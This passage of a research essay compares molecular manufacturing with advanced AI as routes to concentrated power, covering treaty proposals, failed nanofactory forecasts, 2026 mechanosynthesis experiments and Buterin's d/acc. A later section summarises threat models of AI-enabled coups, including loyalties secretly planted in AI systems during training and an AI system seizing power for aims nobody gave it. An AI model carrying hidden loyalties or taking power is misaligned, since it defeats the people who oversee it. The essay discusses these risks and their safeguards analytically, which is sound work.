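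| Gubrud | States, with limits on arms production | Treaty partners | The others probably rearm, unless a common security system can act |
| Howard, peaceful uses | States and those they authorise | Other states' inspectors | The treaty does not bind it |
| Howard, total ban | Nobody | International monitors | It may have the only machines |
| Altmann | Outside the scope of his limits | International inspectors | The others sign and apply political pressure |

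Drexler and CRN accept some form of monopoly to stop the machines from spreading, though CRN's Phoenix expected a single power that suppressed every rival to become oppressive and corrupt. International ownership would make misuse harder because several governments would have to agree to it, but the country hosting the programme might seize the machines.

Members could guard against this by dividing the controls so that none of them could run the machines alone. But the more governments that had to consent, the longer it would take to respond to a cheat. If the programme kept a fixed reserve of 1,000 factories, a cheat who started with one and doubled the number every 12 hours would catch up in five days. Even with a reserve of a million, the programme would have only ten days. A small state would probably run short of electricity before catching up, but a great power might not.

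Letting the machines spread would avoid concentrating power, but it would give more holders the means to launch a catastrophic attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a single holder has a 1% chance of becoming a tyranny each year. The chance over 50 years is about 40%. If there are instead 100 independent holders, each with a 0.1% chance per year of launching a catastrophic attack, the chance of at least one attack in 50 years is more than 99%. Defences that stopped 99% of attacks would reduce the chance of a successful one to about 5%. If they stopped about 90%, the risk of a successful attack would equal the single holder's risk of becoming a tyranny.

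The comparison treats a tyranny and a successful attack as equally bad, but a tyranny might be worse, because without rivals it could last indefinitely. The comparison does show that spreading the machines is much safer than trusting one holder if defence is easy, but that a large number of holders is dangerous if defence is hard, even when each holder is very responsible.

The spread of these weapons could also lead back to oppression. Phoenix wrote in the article on The Kurzweil Library that once weapons or the means of making them had dispersed, preventing guerrilla attacks would require "continuous surveillance of entire populations" or inspecting every cubic millimetre. Altmann thought that inspections thorough enough to control very small weapons might stop national armed forces from working properly, so countries would need to move towards an international monopoly of legitimate force.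 His model was a civil society, where people accept tax audits and safety inspections. But the police in a democracy answer to courts and voters, and there is no world electorate to control an international force.

In Nanotechnology Now, Phoenix proposed that governments let their own citizens observe them and then share the results with other countries, because he feared that spying and hostile inspections would increase tension. Foreign governments might trust thousands of ordinary observers more than official reports. This could work between open societies, but a dictatorship could choose its observers or threaten them, and dictatorships are the governments that others would most want to check.

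### What became of the proposals

Governments adopted none of these plans for molecular manufacturing. Nobody has built a nanofactory, so there has been nothing for an international programme to distribute and no need for active shields. International work on nanotechnology dealt mainly with the safety of materials already in use. In 2008, for example, a working party of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, began a joint programme to test 14 kinds of nanomaterial.

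Howard pointed out that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva already had an agenda item on new weapons of mass destruction, though the item had been dormant since 1978. He did not expect the deadlocked conference to take up nanotechnology, and it never negotiated an inner space treaty.

Governments have considered some of the narrower proposals, for reasons unrelated to nanofactories. Diplomats have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 2022 the UN General Assembly called on states not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, but its resolution is not binding and falls well short of the general ban on space weapons that Gubrud and Altmann wanted.

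## Have the technical claims and forecasts held up?

The more confident forecasts of a nanofactory have failed, but the chemistry behind the idea has held up better. In 2026 researchers in Ottawa used a microscope to bond carbon to silicon at chosen sites, which is the kind of positional assembly Drexler described. Their largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms.

### The dated forecasts

In the 2003 article reprinted by The Kurzweil Library, Phoenix wrote that there was "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and that it might take only ten years. He also thought it would "surely become a priority within a few years". Wang's essay in Nanotechnology Now, from about 2006, put the nanofactory five to fifteen years away. Drexler and Phoenix were more careful in Open Philanthropy's 2015 review, telling it that a powerful form of the technology might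 be possible within a decade, but only with substantial investment and agreement on how to develop it.

| Forecast | Date it fell due | Record at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 2003: a priority within a few years | About 2008 | Wrong |
| Phoenix, 2003: perhaps within ten years | 2013 | Did not happen |
| Phoenix, 2003: almost certainly within thirty years | 2033 | Open, but looks unlikely |
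| Wang, about 2006: five to fifteen years | 2011 to 2021 | Wrong |
| Drexler and Phoenix, 2015: possible within a decade, with money and an agreed route | 2025 | Neither condition was met |

Phoenix offered his ten-year date only as a possibility, so its failure matters little. Wang gave a range of dates, all of which have passed. He also expected human-level AI to come after the nanofactory, because he thought engineers would probably need nanofactory-level technology to reverse-engineer the human brain. AI companies have since made enormous progress with conventional chips, without reverse-engineering the brain, so his reason for expecting that order has not held up.

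Phoenix's main mistake was to think that "much of the basic science work has already been done" and that the rest was engineering. Twenty-three years later, the Ottawa group still described full control over placing and bonding atoms as "a central challenge". Drexler told Open Philanthropy that progress had stalled because scientists did not agree on whether the technology was feasible or how to reach it. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, thought progress was slow mainly because the science was hard. Both explanations could be right. Jones also estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. That total is a tenth of what the US nanotechnology programme received in 2015 alone, so nobody has really tested how fast a well-funded effort would go.

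### What laboratories can build now

The Ottawa group is CBN Nano Technologies, a company that wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing in three dimensions. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company pay for its work. Its researchers include Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal needle over a surface and measures a tiny electric current between the two. IBM researchers used one to spell out the company's name in single atoms. CBN reversed the arrangement by putting a flat silicon chip on the moving part and standing tall molecules on the surface opposite, so that each molecule serves as both needle and tool. The molecule is a small cage on three legs, topped by a germanium atom that holds two carbon atoms under an iodine cap.

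Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they transfer the carbon. They use voltage pulses to knock two hydrogen atoms off a hydrogen-covered chip, leaving two open bonds at the chosen site. They then remove the iodine cap from a tool, line the tool up with the site and switch off the voltage. They repeatedly push the chip and the tool together, pull them apart and take a new image, going 0.05 nanometres closer each time, until the carbon bonds to the silicon. As the chip moves away, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks and the carbon pair stays on the chip.

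This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. Adding a second pair beside the first worked in 71 of 73. Cowie and colleagues also added carbon to carbon already in place, producing four-atom chains. This is a first step from patterning a surface to building up from it. They worked at 4 kelvin, or about −269°C.

In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report that they also removed single silicon atoms from a chip. They removed about ten, in an L shape, at 77 kelvin (−196°C), which laboratories can reach with liquid nitrogen.

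AI has begun to operate such microscopes. Adrien's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (2026) reports that an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States spent more than 25 hours moving molecules one at a time to build a tiny structure with electronic properties that the researchers had chosen beforehand. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) presents the method as a way to make custom materials with atomic precision. It could spare people a lot of tedious work, but at this speed it is still a laboratory technique.

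Other researchers start from biology. In DNA origami, they mix a long strand of DNA with many short ones that fold it into a planned shape. Trillions of copies can form at once in a test tube, so quantity is much less of a problem than when building with a microscope. But the products are soft, and chemists do not position each molecule individually. Dam (2026), in *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics*, reports that researchers have progressed from fixed shapes to structures that move, with possible uses in sensors and drug delivery. Stability, scale and manufacturing are still obstacles.

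Protein design has advanced faster, thanks largely to AI. Programs such as AlphaFold predict the shape a protein will fold into, and others can propose new proteins for a given purpose. In *Engines of Creation at 40*, Ventura (2026) counts this among the foundations that are "no longer hypothetical", along with artificial molecular machines and robotic laboratories. Ventura still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal. AI has so far helped most with designing molecules, and a nanofactory would also need machinery to put them together.

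Some of the new money goes to projects that sound closer to a nanofactory than they are. *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch* (Popa, 2026) reports on a company whose "Matter Compiler" builds tiny machines directly from code. Its founder, Holden (2026), says that different code will produce a different machine, the generality that alarmed the writers on nanofactories. But he measures the machines' features in microns, and a cube of diamond one micron across contains about 176 billion atoms, so the process is very fine conventional manufacturing.

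### From 18 atoms to a factory

A kilogram of carbon contains about 50 trillion trillion atoms, and CBN places them two at a time. If the Ottawa microscope made one transfer per second, far faster than its image-by-image method allows, it would still be a million times slower than Drexler's target for a single device.

Errors are as serious a problem as speed. If each placement succeeds 97% of the time, a pattern of nine placements comes out right about three times in four. With a hundred placements, the chance is about 5%. For a part with a million placements to have an even chance of being perfect, the error rate would have to be about 40,000 times lower than CBN's best. A factory could tolerate a higher error rate if it could correct its mistakes or if its parts still worked with a few atoms out of place. Blue and colleagues removed stray silicon atoms and call this a preliminary form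 of error correction.

The apparatus also makes none of its own parts. Chemists synthesise the tools by conventional chemistry, and each tool delivers one pair of carbon atoms before the operators switch to a new one. The microscope needs an extreme vacuum and extreme cold. CBN has demonstrated the basic step of molecular manufacturing, but it has not built a moving part, a machine that could repeat the step by itself, or a factory that could copy itself.

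### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought the remaining gap was impossible to close. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need many fingers to control every atom around the site of a reaction. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into a space about a nanometre across. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that had bonded to a finger would not always come off at the right moment.

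Drexler and several colleagues replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. In *Nanosystems*, each tool handles only one reactive molecule, and the surroundings hold the other atoms in place. They also pointed out that the ribosome, the machine in every living cell that joins amino acids into proteins in a set order, works without fingers.

Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but enzymes need water, and he did not see how a machine that worked in water could make steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would work dry and contain no enzymes. Smalley then said that simply pushing two molecules together would not make them react as intended. Open Philanthropy spoke to five people who knew the field, and none of them suggested that the exchange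 had settled whether the technology was feasible.

CBN's experiments have since settled part of the dispute. They work without water or enzymes. The tool holds its carbon by a single bond, and the researchers move the chip straight towards the tool and back, yet the carbon usually ends up where they want it. Smalley was wrong to think that this could not work at all.

He was right that stickiness would be a problem. On bare silicon, Blue and colleagues found that the tool gave up its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it kept the carbon and tore a silicon atom out of the chip. They then made a version with shorter legs and with carbon in place of the germanium, to strengthen the bond that had been breaking. It pulled out silicon in all 163 attempts. Cowie and colleagues got the opposite result by covering the chip with hydrogen and exposing only the bonds they wanted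 to use. Chemists can therefore control whether a tool lets go, but they may have to work out how to do so separately for each reaction.

The number of reactions a factory would need is uncertain. Phoenix wrote in Nanotechnology Now that a small number might be enough, since a few kinds of bond in the right places can produce a great variety of shapes. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, told Open Philanthropy that he expected the method to work only for a limited range of materials. Both could be right if those materials include a strong one such as diamond, but a factory that could only make surface patterns on silicon would not be a military concern.

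### Water, heat and surfaces

Jones argued, most fully in his 2004 book *Soft Machines*, that Drexler's designs were too much like ordinary machinery made smaller. In water, molecules constantly bombard anything a few nanometres across, the liquid resists its movement as treacle would resist a larger object, and surfaces stick together. Living cells use soft parts that exploit these conditions, whereas rigid gears and bearings would have to work despite them.

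This is a strong objection to tiny robots in the bloodstream or soil, but a weaker one to a sealed, dry nanofactory. The factory would still have to take in raw material, and Jones doubted that it could easily do so without letting in water or stray molecules that could react with its machinery.

Heat makes the parts of every design jiggle. A part held by a spring of stiffness k moves an average distance of about √(k_BT/k), where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, that is about 0.02 nanometres, well within Drexler's target of 0.1 nanometres. With a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre, more like a soft biological structure, it is 0.2 nanometres, which is longer than the bond between two carbon atoms. Drexler therefore needed very stiff materials. CBN has avoided most of the problem by working at 4 kelvin. By the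 same formula, its tools would jiggle almost nine times as far at room temperature.

Jones also warned that small pieces of hard material might not keep the shape an engineer gave them, because surface atoms have unused bonds and may rearrange to fill them. Blue and colleagues saw this when they removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows and some of the remaining atoms paired up in a new position. The carbon patterns on hydrogen-covered silicon were much more stable, staying intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin. Covering unused bonds with hydrogen is also a standard part of Drexler's designs, so the objection limits what engineers could build but does not rule out the whole approach.

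Drexler now prefers to start with soft biological molecules and use them to build harder machines in stages. Jones told Open Philanthropy that he could not see how anyone would make that transition, though he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds.

### The 2006 review

The US Congress asked the National Research Council to study whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and the council's committee gave the question four pages in its 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the committee found no specific error in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them as a guide to what future factories could do, because it thought nobody could reliably predict their range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency. It recommended funding experiments, which is roughly what the Canadian government later did.

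Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive in 2004, when it reported that it had "seen no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed work. But Open Philanthropy points out that the two relevant pages of the Royal Society's report seem to be about the 1986 idea of a universal assembler, which Drexler had already dropped. Several of the other objections also apply only to some designs.

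| Objection | What it applies to | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fat fingers | Machines that grip loose atoms | CBN's tools avoid it |
| Sticky fingers | Any machine that transfers atoms or molecules | CBN has solved it for a few reactions |
| Enzymes need water | Machines based on biological molecules | Irrelevant to a dry nanofactory |
| Heat | Every design, but soft ones most | CBN's results come from 77 kelvin or below |
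| Surfaces rearrange | Small, hard parts | Happens on bare silicon, but not in CBN's carbon patterns |
| Contamination | Every dry factory | Nobody has tried at that scale |
| Unpredictable speed and error rates | Every forecast of performance | Still unpredictable |

The committee's point about performance damages the military argument most, because a factory's doubling time depends on its speed, error rate and energy use. Phoenix's 12-hour estimate could be wrong by a large factor even if every reaction in his design worked.

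### Later assessments

Open Philanthropy concluded in 2015 that there was no scientific consensus on whether molecular manufacturing is feasible, and no generally accepted proof or refutation. The people it interviewed mostly found some form of the technology plausible in principle. This was a shallow investigation that relied heavily on Drexler's own perspective, and Nick Beckstead, who prepared it, had previously worked with Drexler. But two of the five people interviewed, Jones and Moriarty, were sceptics.

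In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022), Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant doctorate, gave estimates that he called "very made up". He thought there was a 20 to 70% chance that "advanced nanotechnology" was possible at all, meaning machines that could make their own weight in high-performance products within about three days, at $1,000 a kilogram or less. If it was possible, his median date for it was 2110. He put the chance of its arriving by 2040 at 4 to 5%.

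Most of that 4 to 5% depends on AI. Snodin estimated a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He multiplied this by a 50% chance that the nanotechnology is feasible and a 40% chance that the AI would then produce it in time, which gives about 3%. The remaining 1 to 2% covers nanotechnology that arrives before such AI. He invited readers to substitute their own numbers, and 16% looks low after the AI progress of the past four years. Replacing it with 60% would raise the AI part of the estimate to 12%.

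Snodin guessed that researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years. At that pace they would need another three centuries, near the top of Hanson's 2013 range of 100 to 300 years. A median of 2110 therefore already assumes that progress will speed up. Snodin also guessed that $10 million to $100 million a year was going into reasonably well-directed work, mostly at CBN's parent company and a firm called Zyvex. He did not think their microscope-based approach was the most promising, but he thought it was perhaps the most likely to produce a surprise. CBN's 2026 results are better than he might have expected, though they do not change the overall picture much.

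In *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* (2014), written for a US defence programme, Margaret Kosal of the Georgia Institute of Technology examined military work on nanotechnology in the broad sense. She concluded that the idea of a new class of weapons that would alter the geopolitical landscape "remains to be realized". The US Department of Defense had proposed spending $289.4 million on nanotechnology in 2013, but only $6.2 million of that, about 2%, was for manufacturing. Russia had announced a $7 billion national programme in 2007, and Kosal could find out very little about its military side. Her evidence is good on what governments had funded openly, but it cannot exclude a secret project.

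### What the missed dates leave standing

Phoenix and Wang claimed that nanofactories would arrive soon and that they would be destabilising if they arrived. The first claim has held up badly, but the delay is not evidence against the second, which is conditional on arrival. Snodin estimated the two separately. He gave a 1 to 2% chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 without transformative AI first, and about a 70% chance that it would have very dramatic effects if it did arrive that way, which implies roughly a 1% chance of dramatic effects by that route. Further delay would lower the first estimate but not the second. Dramatic effects also need not be bad. Snodin thought the technology might reduce the danger from weapons by giving states something more useful than nuclear or biological arms.

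Evidence about how the factories would perform could weaken the second claim. If a factory took a month to copy itself instead of 12 hours, a five-day lead would give an advantage of about 12%, rather than the thousandfold advantage in the earlier example. Signs that rivals would see the technology coming would also weaken the claim. Most of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a close observer was extremely unlikely to be taken by surprise, unless a government ran a secret crash programme. Snodin expected that even a secret programme would probably be noticed, for example because the relevant academics would suddenly stop publishing. CBN does publish, but it keeps its underlying data proprietary.

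Slow progress so far is weaker evidence against the predicted exponential growth than it looks. That growth would start only once a factory could copy itself, and all of the delay has come before that point. Slow development would give governments more time to prepare, but the growth afterwards could still be fast.

It is just as hard to judge in advance whether the weapons would favour the attacker. Kosal suggests dividing the cost of attacking by the cost of defending, a measure she takes from the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann. A ratio below one favours the attacker. For example, if a defender had to spend $3 to stop every $1 of attack, the ratio would be one third. Nobody can yet estimate either cost for weapons from a nanofactory. Kosal adds that when states cannot tell whether a rival's nanotechnology is for attack or defence, they have an incentive to assume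 the worst.

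## Why do some technology optimists treat AI as the exception?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also asks whether a technology favours attack or defence, but he applies the test to everything from vaccines to encryption. In November 2023 he explained why he makes an exception for AI in an essay called "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who made no exception for AI and thought that slowing it down would cost lives.

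Other enthusiasts have come to share Buterin's fear. Jack Clark was a technology journalist before he helped found Anthropic, a leading AI company. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), he writes that he reached his view of AI "reluctantly", having always been fascinated by technology.

### Why AI and not the rest

Buterin starts from how much technology has improved people's lives. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he pointed to a chart of life expectancy over a century. It shows dips for the big wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward, but the upward trend outweighs them. Germany was a much better place to live in 1955 than in 1930, despite Nazi rule and the Second World War. He therefore thinks that delaying technology by even a decade is extremely harmful. But he does not expect the profit motive to pick the right technologies, so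 he thinks people have to choose which ones to speed up.

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he had given "three big reasons" for treating AI differently, starting with the risk of extinction. People who call AI just another technology are comparing it to inventions like the printing press, which angered many people but turned out well. Buterin thinks AI may belong with a much rarer kind of event, in which a more intelligent or powerful species replaces another. He put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at about 10% in 2023 and 8 or 9% a year later.

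People might also survive but lose control. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, quotes Buterin's comparison of AI to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old but could probably talk the child into signing a release. Buterin also expects societies that leave decisions to machines to outcompete those that insist on human control, until people are little more than pets.

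Michael Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute, finds this plausible but incomplete. Chess is very competitive and computers are vastly better at it than people, yet people still run the world championship. The example is not very reassuring, because chess organisers can keep computers out of a tournament, while an army that does without them may lose to one that uses them.

Buterin's other great worry in the essay is concentrated power, and he begins with transport rather than AI. He writes that modern transport made distance a weaker limit on central governments, which helped produce the totalitarian empires of the 1940s, and that surveillance is now removing another limit. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described how the Russian authorities let a protest go ahead, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and knock on their doors days or months later.

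AI makes this older trend worse. But an argument about concentrated power applies to any technology that concentrates it, whereas the arguments about extinction and loss of control depend on AI being a new kind of mind. Buterin says his programme would make sense even if the fears about AI proved largely unfounded.

### Ruling without people

The power-concentration argument is strongest when it starts from the fact that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A dictator needs soldiers to arrest protesters, officials to collect taxes and workers to run the power stations, and any of them can refuse.

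Such refusals have ended coups. In March 1920 right-wing troops took Berlin and the German government fled, but civil servants refused to carry out the plotters' orders and workers went on a general strike. The coup collapsed within days. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and that coup failed too. But the check is unreliable. A Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, but other commanders obeyed.

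If AI could do all of this work, rulers would no longer have to worry about refusals. Buterin noted that OpenAI was serving more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he feared that similar methods would let a 500-person elite, "or even a 5-person board", control a whole country. OpenAI had more than 200,000 customers per employee, while the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about one full-time employee for every 180 inhabitants. The difference is more than a thousandfold, though the ratios are not really comparable because answering a customer's questions is much easier than policing a citizen.

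Robot armies would remove a check on war as well as on oppression, because even dictators have needed some political legitimacy to fight a war for months or years. Buterin imagines a dictator who gets drunk at ten in the evening, takes offence at something online at eleven and sends robots across a neighbour's border before midnight. Nielsen admitted that he had largely missed this point.

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examined how such a seizure of power might happen in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They described three routes:

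- A head of state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- Someone could hide a loyalty in the systems during training, so that they behaved normally until the coup.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

A plotter with sole access to the best AI systems would find it easier to plant hidden loyalties in weaker systems that the army later bought.

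The researchers wanted AI developers to train systems to refuse to help with coups, and independent auditors to check those systems for hidden loyalties. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, whom Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed in December 2025, also wanted several branches of government to have the best AI systems, so that each could restrain the others.

Nielsen raises a puzzle that counts against the argument. Apple, Google and Microsoft know far more about him than the Stasi knew about East Germans, yet behave much better. The usual explanations, such as that Apple has no police force, don't satisfy him. Part of the explanation may be that these companies depend on employees who can resign or leak, and on courts they do not control. AI might weaken these checks. Timing also matters, because a ruler with brilliant software but few robots would still need human soldiers.

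### A state, a faction or a machine

People use "takeover" for three quite different outcomes. The table shows how each would change if engineers learned to build AI that always obeyed whoever controlled it.

| Who takes power | How it happens | Effect of perfectly obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| One state, over other states | It gets far ahead and uses its lead | Makes it easier |
| A faction, over its own state | It controls the AI that runs the army and government | Makes it easier |
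| An AI system, over people | It pursues aims that nobody gave it | Prevents it |

People would be concentrating power only if a state or a faction gained the decisive advantage. Drexler's and Gubrud's arguments were mainly about one state dominating the others.

Forethought's researchers pointed out that a coup and a machine takeover would look similar. In both, humanity builds superhuman AI and the AI seizes power, but in a coup it does so for the small group that controls it. They also thought that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the country with the leading AI first, so a coup could lead to that country dominating the rest.

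The remedies for AI-assisted coups and for machine takeover partly conflict. An AI that refuses to help with a coup must sometimes disobey the people in charge of it, and engineers who fear a machine takeover are very cautious about allowing that. Such refusals would also do little to stop a legitimate government from using AI, within its own laws, to dominate other countries.

### Defence without a protector

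In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) defines his programme as building technologies that shift the balance towards defence without handing more power to central authorities. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. His examples include air filters, vaccines that anyone can make from published instructions, and secure software.

He explains the definition by describing what happens when each part is removed. If people spread technology widely but ignore defence, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and then ruling permanently. If they build defences but do not care who controls them, the central authority itself becomes a danger. Drexler's active shields had the same problem. If they try to stop progress, whoever cheats gets ahead.

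The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who expected superintelligent AI within about six years, which might leave too little time to install defenses such as better air filters. He replied with two stopgaps, the milder of which is legal liability for harm done by AI, including for anyone whose equipment an AI hijacks. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

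The cut would work through a chip in industrial AI hardware. The hardware would stop running unless the chip received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military. The signatures would work for all devices or none, so no government could exempt its own. Any one of the bodies could therefore halt industrial AI everywhere, but none could use the system to gain an advantage. This kind of central power is much safer than owning the only superintelligence. The system would still fail against a state that could make its own chips.

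Buterin does not think many competing AIs would keep the peace by themselves. Exponential growth would only preserve a leader's proportional advantage, as with identical nanofactories, but he told 80,000 Hours that a small lead would widen if growth were faster than exponential. For example, one project might start 10% ahead of another that is initially growing by 10% a month. If each project's growth rate is proportional to its capability, the leader would be about 1.2 times as capable as the other after five months, 1.8 times after eight, and 11 times after nine.

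The worst case Buterin described is a sudden leap, and his first example was the "discovery of nanotechnology". Whoever made the discovery could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else and then "take over everything". So he has seen nanotechnology as a source of decisive power, but as a way to win the AI race rather than a second exception alongside AI. Nanotechnology was also not among the subjects of the first big d/acc event in 2024, which were biological, physical, cyber and information defence, plus neurotechnology.

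Buterin's later writing is more and more about who controls AI. In 2025 he rejected former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then more or less force China to accept limits. Buterin thought it better to limit everyone equally. In a later essay, "Balance of power", he worries about corporations and an uncontrolled civil society as well as the state, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*.

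Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, applies the same objection to companies that regard themselves as responsible. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against the view that worried employees should leave the leading AI companies and raise the alarm. He wanted to keep open a "plan C", in which the most safety-minded companies get as far ahead as they can and use the lead to make their AI safe. Buterin replied that this plan amounts to the same thing as the openly domineering ones, because in both, the people who think they are the good guys speed up. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he added that if several laboratories followed the plan, each could see the others as dangerous, which would lead to an arms race.

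Alexander does not want a race either. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his reply that he would prefer a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, or failing that, a pause among the safety-minded companies. He and Buterin disagree about what to do if talks on a pause fail. Buterin would make models publicly available and spread defences widely, with international oversight. This makes a monopoly less likely, but it also gives more people any dangerous abilities the models have, so it depends on defence being fairly easy.

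### Objections to the exception

Nielsen's main criticism of Buterin's programme is that it has no answer to "recipes for ruin", Nielsen's term for technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make if people knew how. He thinks ignorance may be the only sensible protection against them. If such recipes exist, AI is not the only technology that needs an exception, and a general policy of building faster could lead people to discover one of the recipes.

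Nielsen also doubts that people can sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones. Many countries have described their nuclear weapons as defensive, and a country could kill people by withholding a vaccine. Even when a technology is clearly protective, the market may not supply enough of it. The makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he complains that Buterin does not say how to change this.

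On decentralisation, Buterin cited nine polls of his Twitter followers. In each, they chose between giving one group a monopoly on advanced AI with a ten-year lead and delaying AI by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen partly shares this sentiment but points out that people who follow the founder of a decentralised currency are bound to dislike central control.

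O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to the exception for a different reason. He accuses technology leaders of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. On this view, treating AI as uniquely dangerous helps to concentrate power. That is a fair criticism of a company that asks for trust because its product is so dangerous, but it hardly applies to Buterin, who draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger.

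### When nanotechnology seemed more urgent

Even the people who now fear AI most did not always treat it as the exception. In early 1999 Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known advocates of stopping AI development, told a mailing list that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He thought the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself far beyond human ability was 2020, which would be too late.

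He therefore wanted to hurry AI. His most optimistic estimate was that his project might succeed in 2006, but he thought the war could come as early as 2003. With so little time, he wrote, "I'm not being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept", meaning what kind of superhuman intelligence. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build such an intelligence, and the institute predicted on its website that it would succeed between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

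The war did not happen, and Yudkowsky later concluded that an AI built in haste would probably kill everyone. Anyone who had followed his early advice would have accepted a greater danger to escape a smaller or more distant one. Alexander's plan C is similar, but the danger it tries to escape is reckless AI companies rather than nanotechnology, and Alexander is much pickier about the AI.

Bostrom argued more carefully for the same order, superintelligence before nanotechnology, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of sudden human extinction, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence, though he offered the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion. He thought superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences,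 while getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Gubrud had feared the same speed-up, and Bostrom's argument works only if the superintelligence is already safe and in responsible hands.

In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. Their *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* gives these median answers.

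| Cause | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The participants thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to cause extinction, and more likely to cause a smaller catastrophe. They rated the weapons ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to end humanity, which was consistent with what Drexler and CRN had been saying about gray goo.

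These numbers are weak evidence about the real risks. The survey was informal, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes probably worry about them more than most experts do. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They also asked only about deaths, so a state that used either technology to conquer the world without much bloodshed, and then ruled it forever, would not have counted.

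## Does the power-concentration argument apply equally to mature molecular manufacturing?

Several of the writers who warned about molecular manufacturing expected advanced AI to give states similar power. Drexler wrote in *Engines of Creation* that states could use advanced AI "to similar ends" as assemblers. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". The systems would not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Educating a person takes about 20 years, but a state could copy one of these systems as fast as it could make computers.

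In his 2003 article on The Kurzweil Library, Phoenix judged that only programmable computers, by which he meant ordinary computers rather than AI, might rival molecular manufacturing in flexibility. He thought a few other technologies might be equally dangerous but would be easier to control. He did not include AI in his list of risks.

None of these writers worked through the comparison in detail. It is difficult because each technology would probably arrive with some of the other. The fairest way to start is to consider each without the other. The first case is AI that fits Gubrud's definition but has only ordinary factories to work with. The second is nanofactories as good as Phoenix's, whose owners still rely on people and ordinary software.

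### What a month's lead is worth

Nanofactories would give a larger advantage in production than AI would. If solar power limited them to one doubling every three days, a month's lead would allow ten extra doublings. The leader would then have about 1,000 times the follower's capacity until the leader ran out of room to grow.

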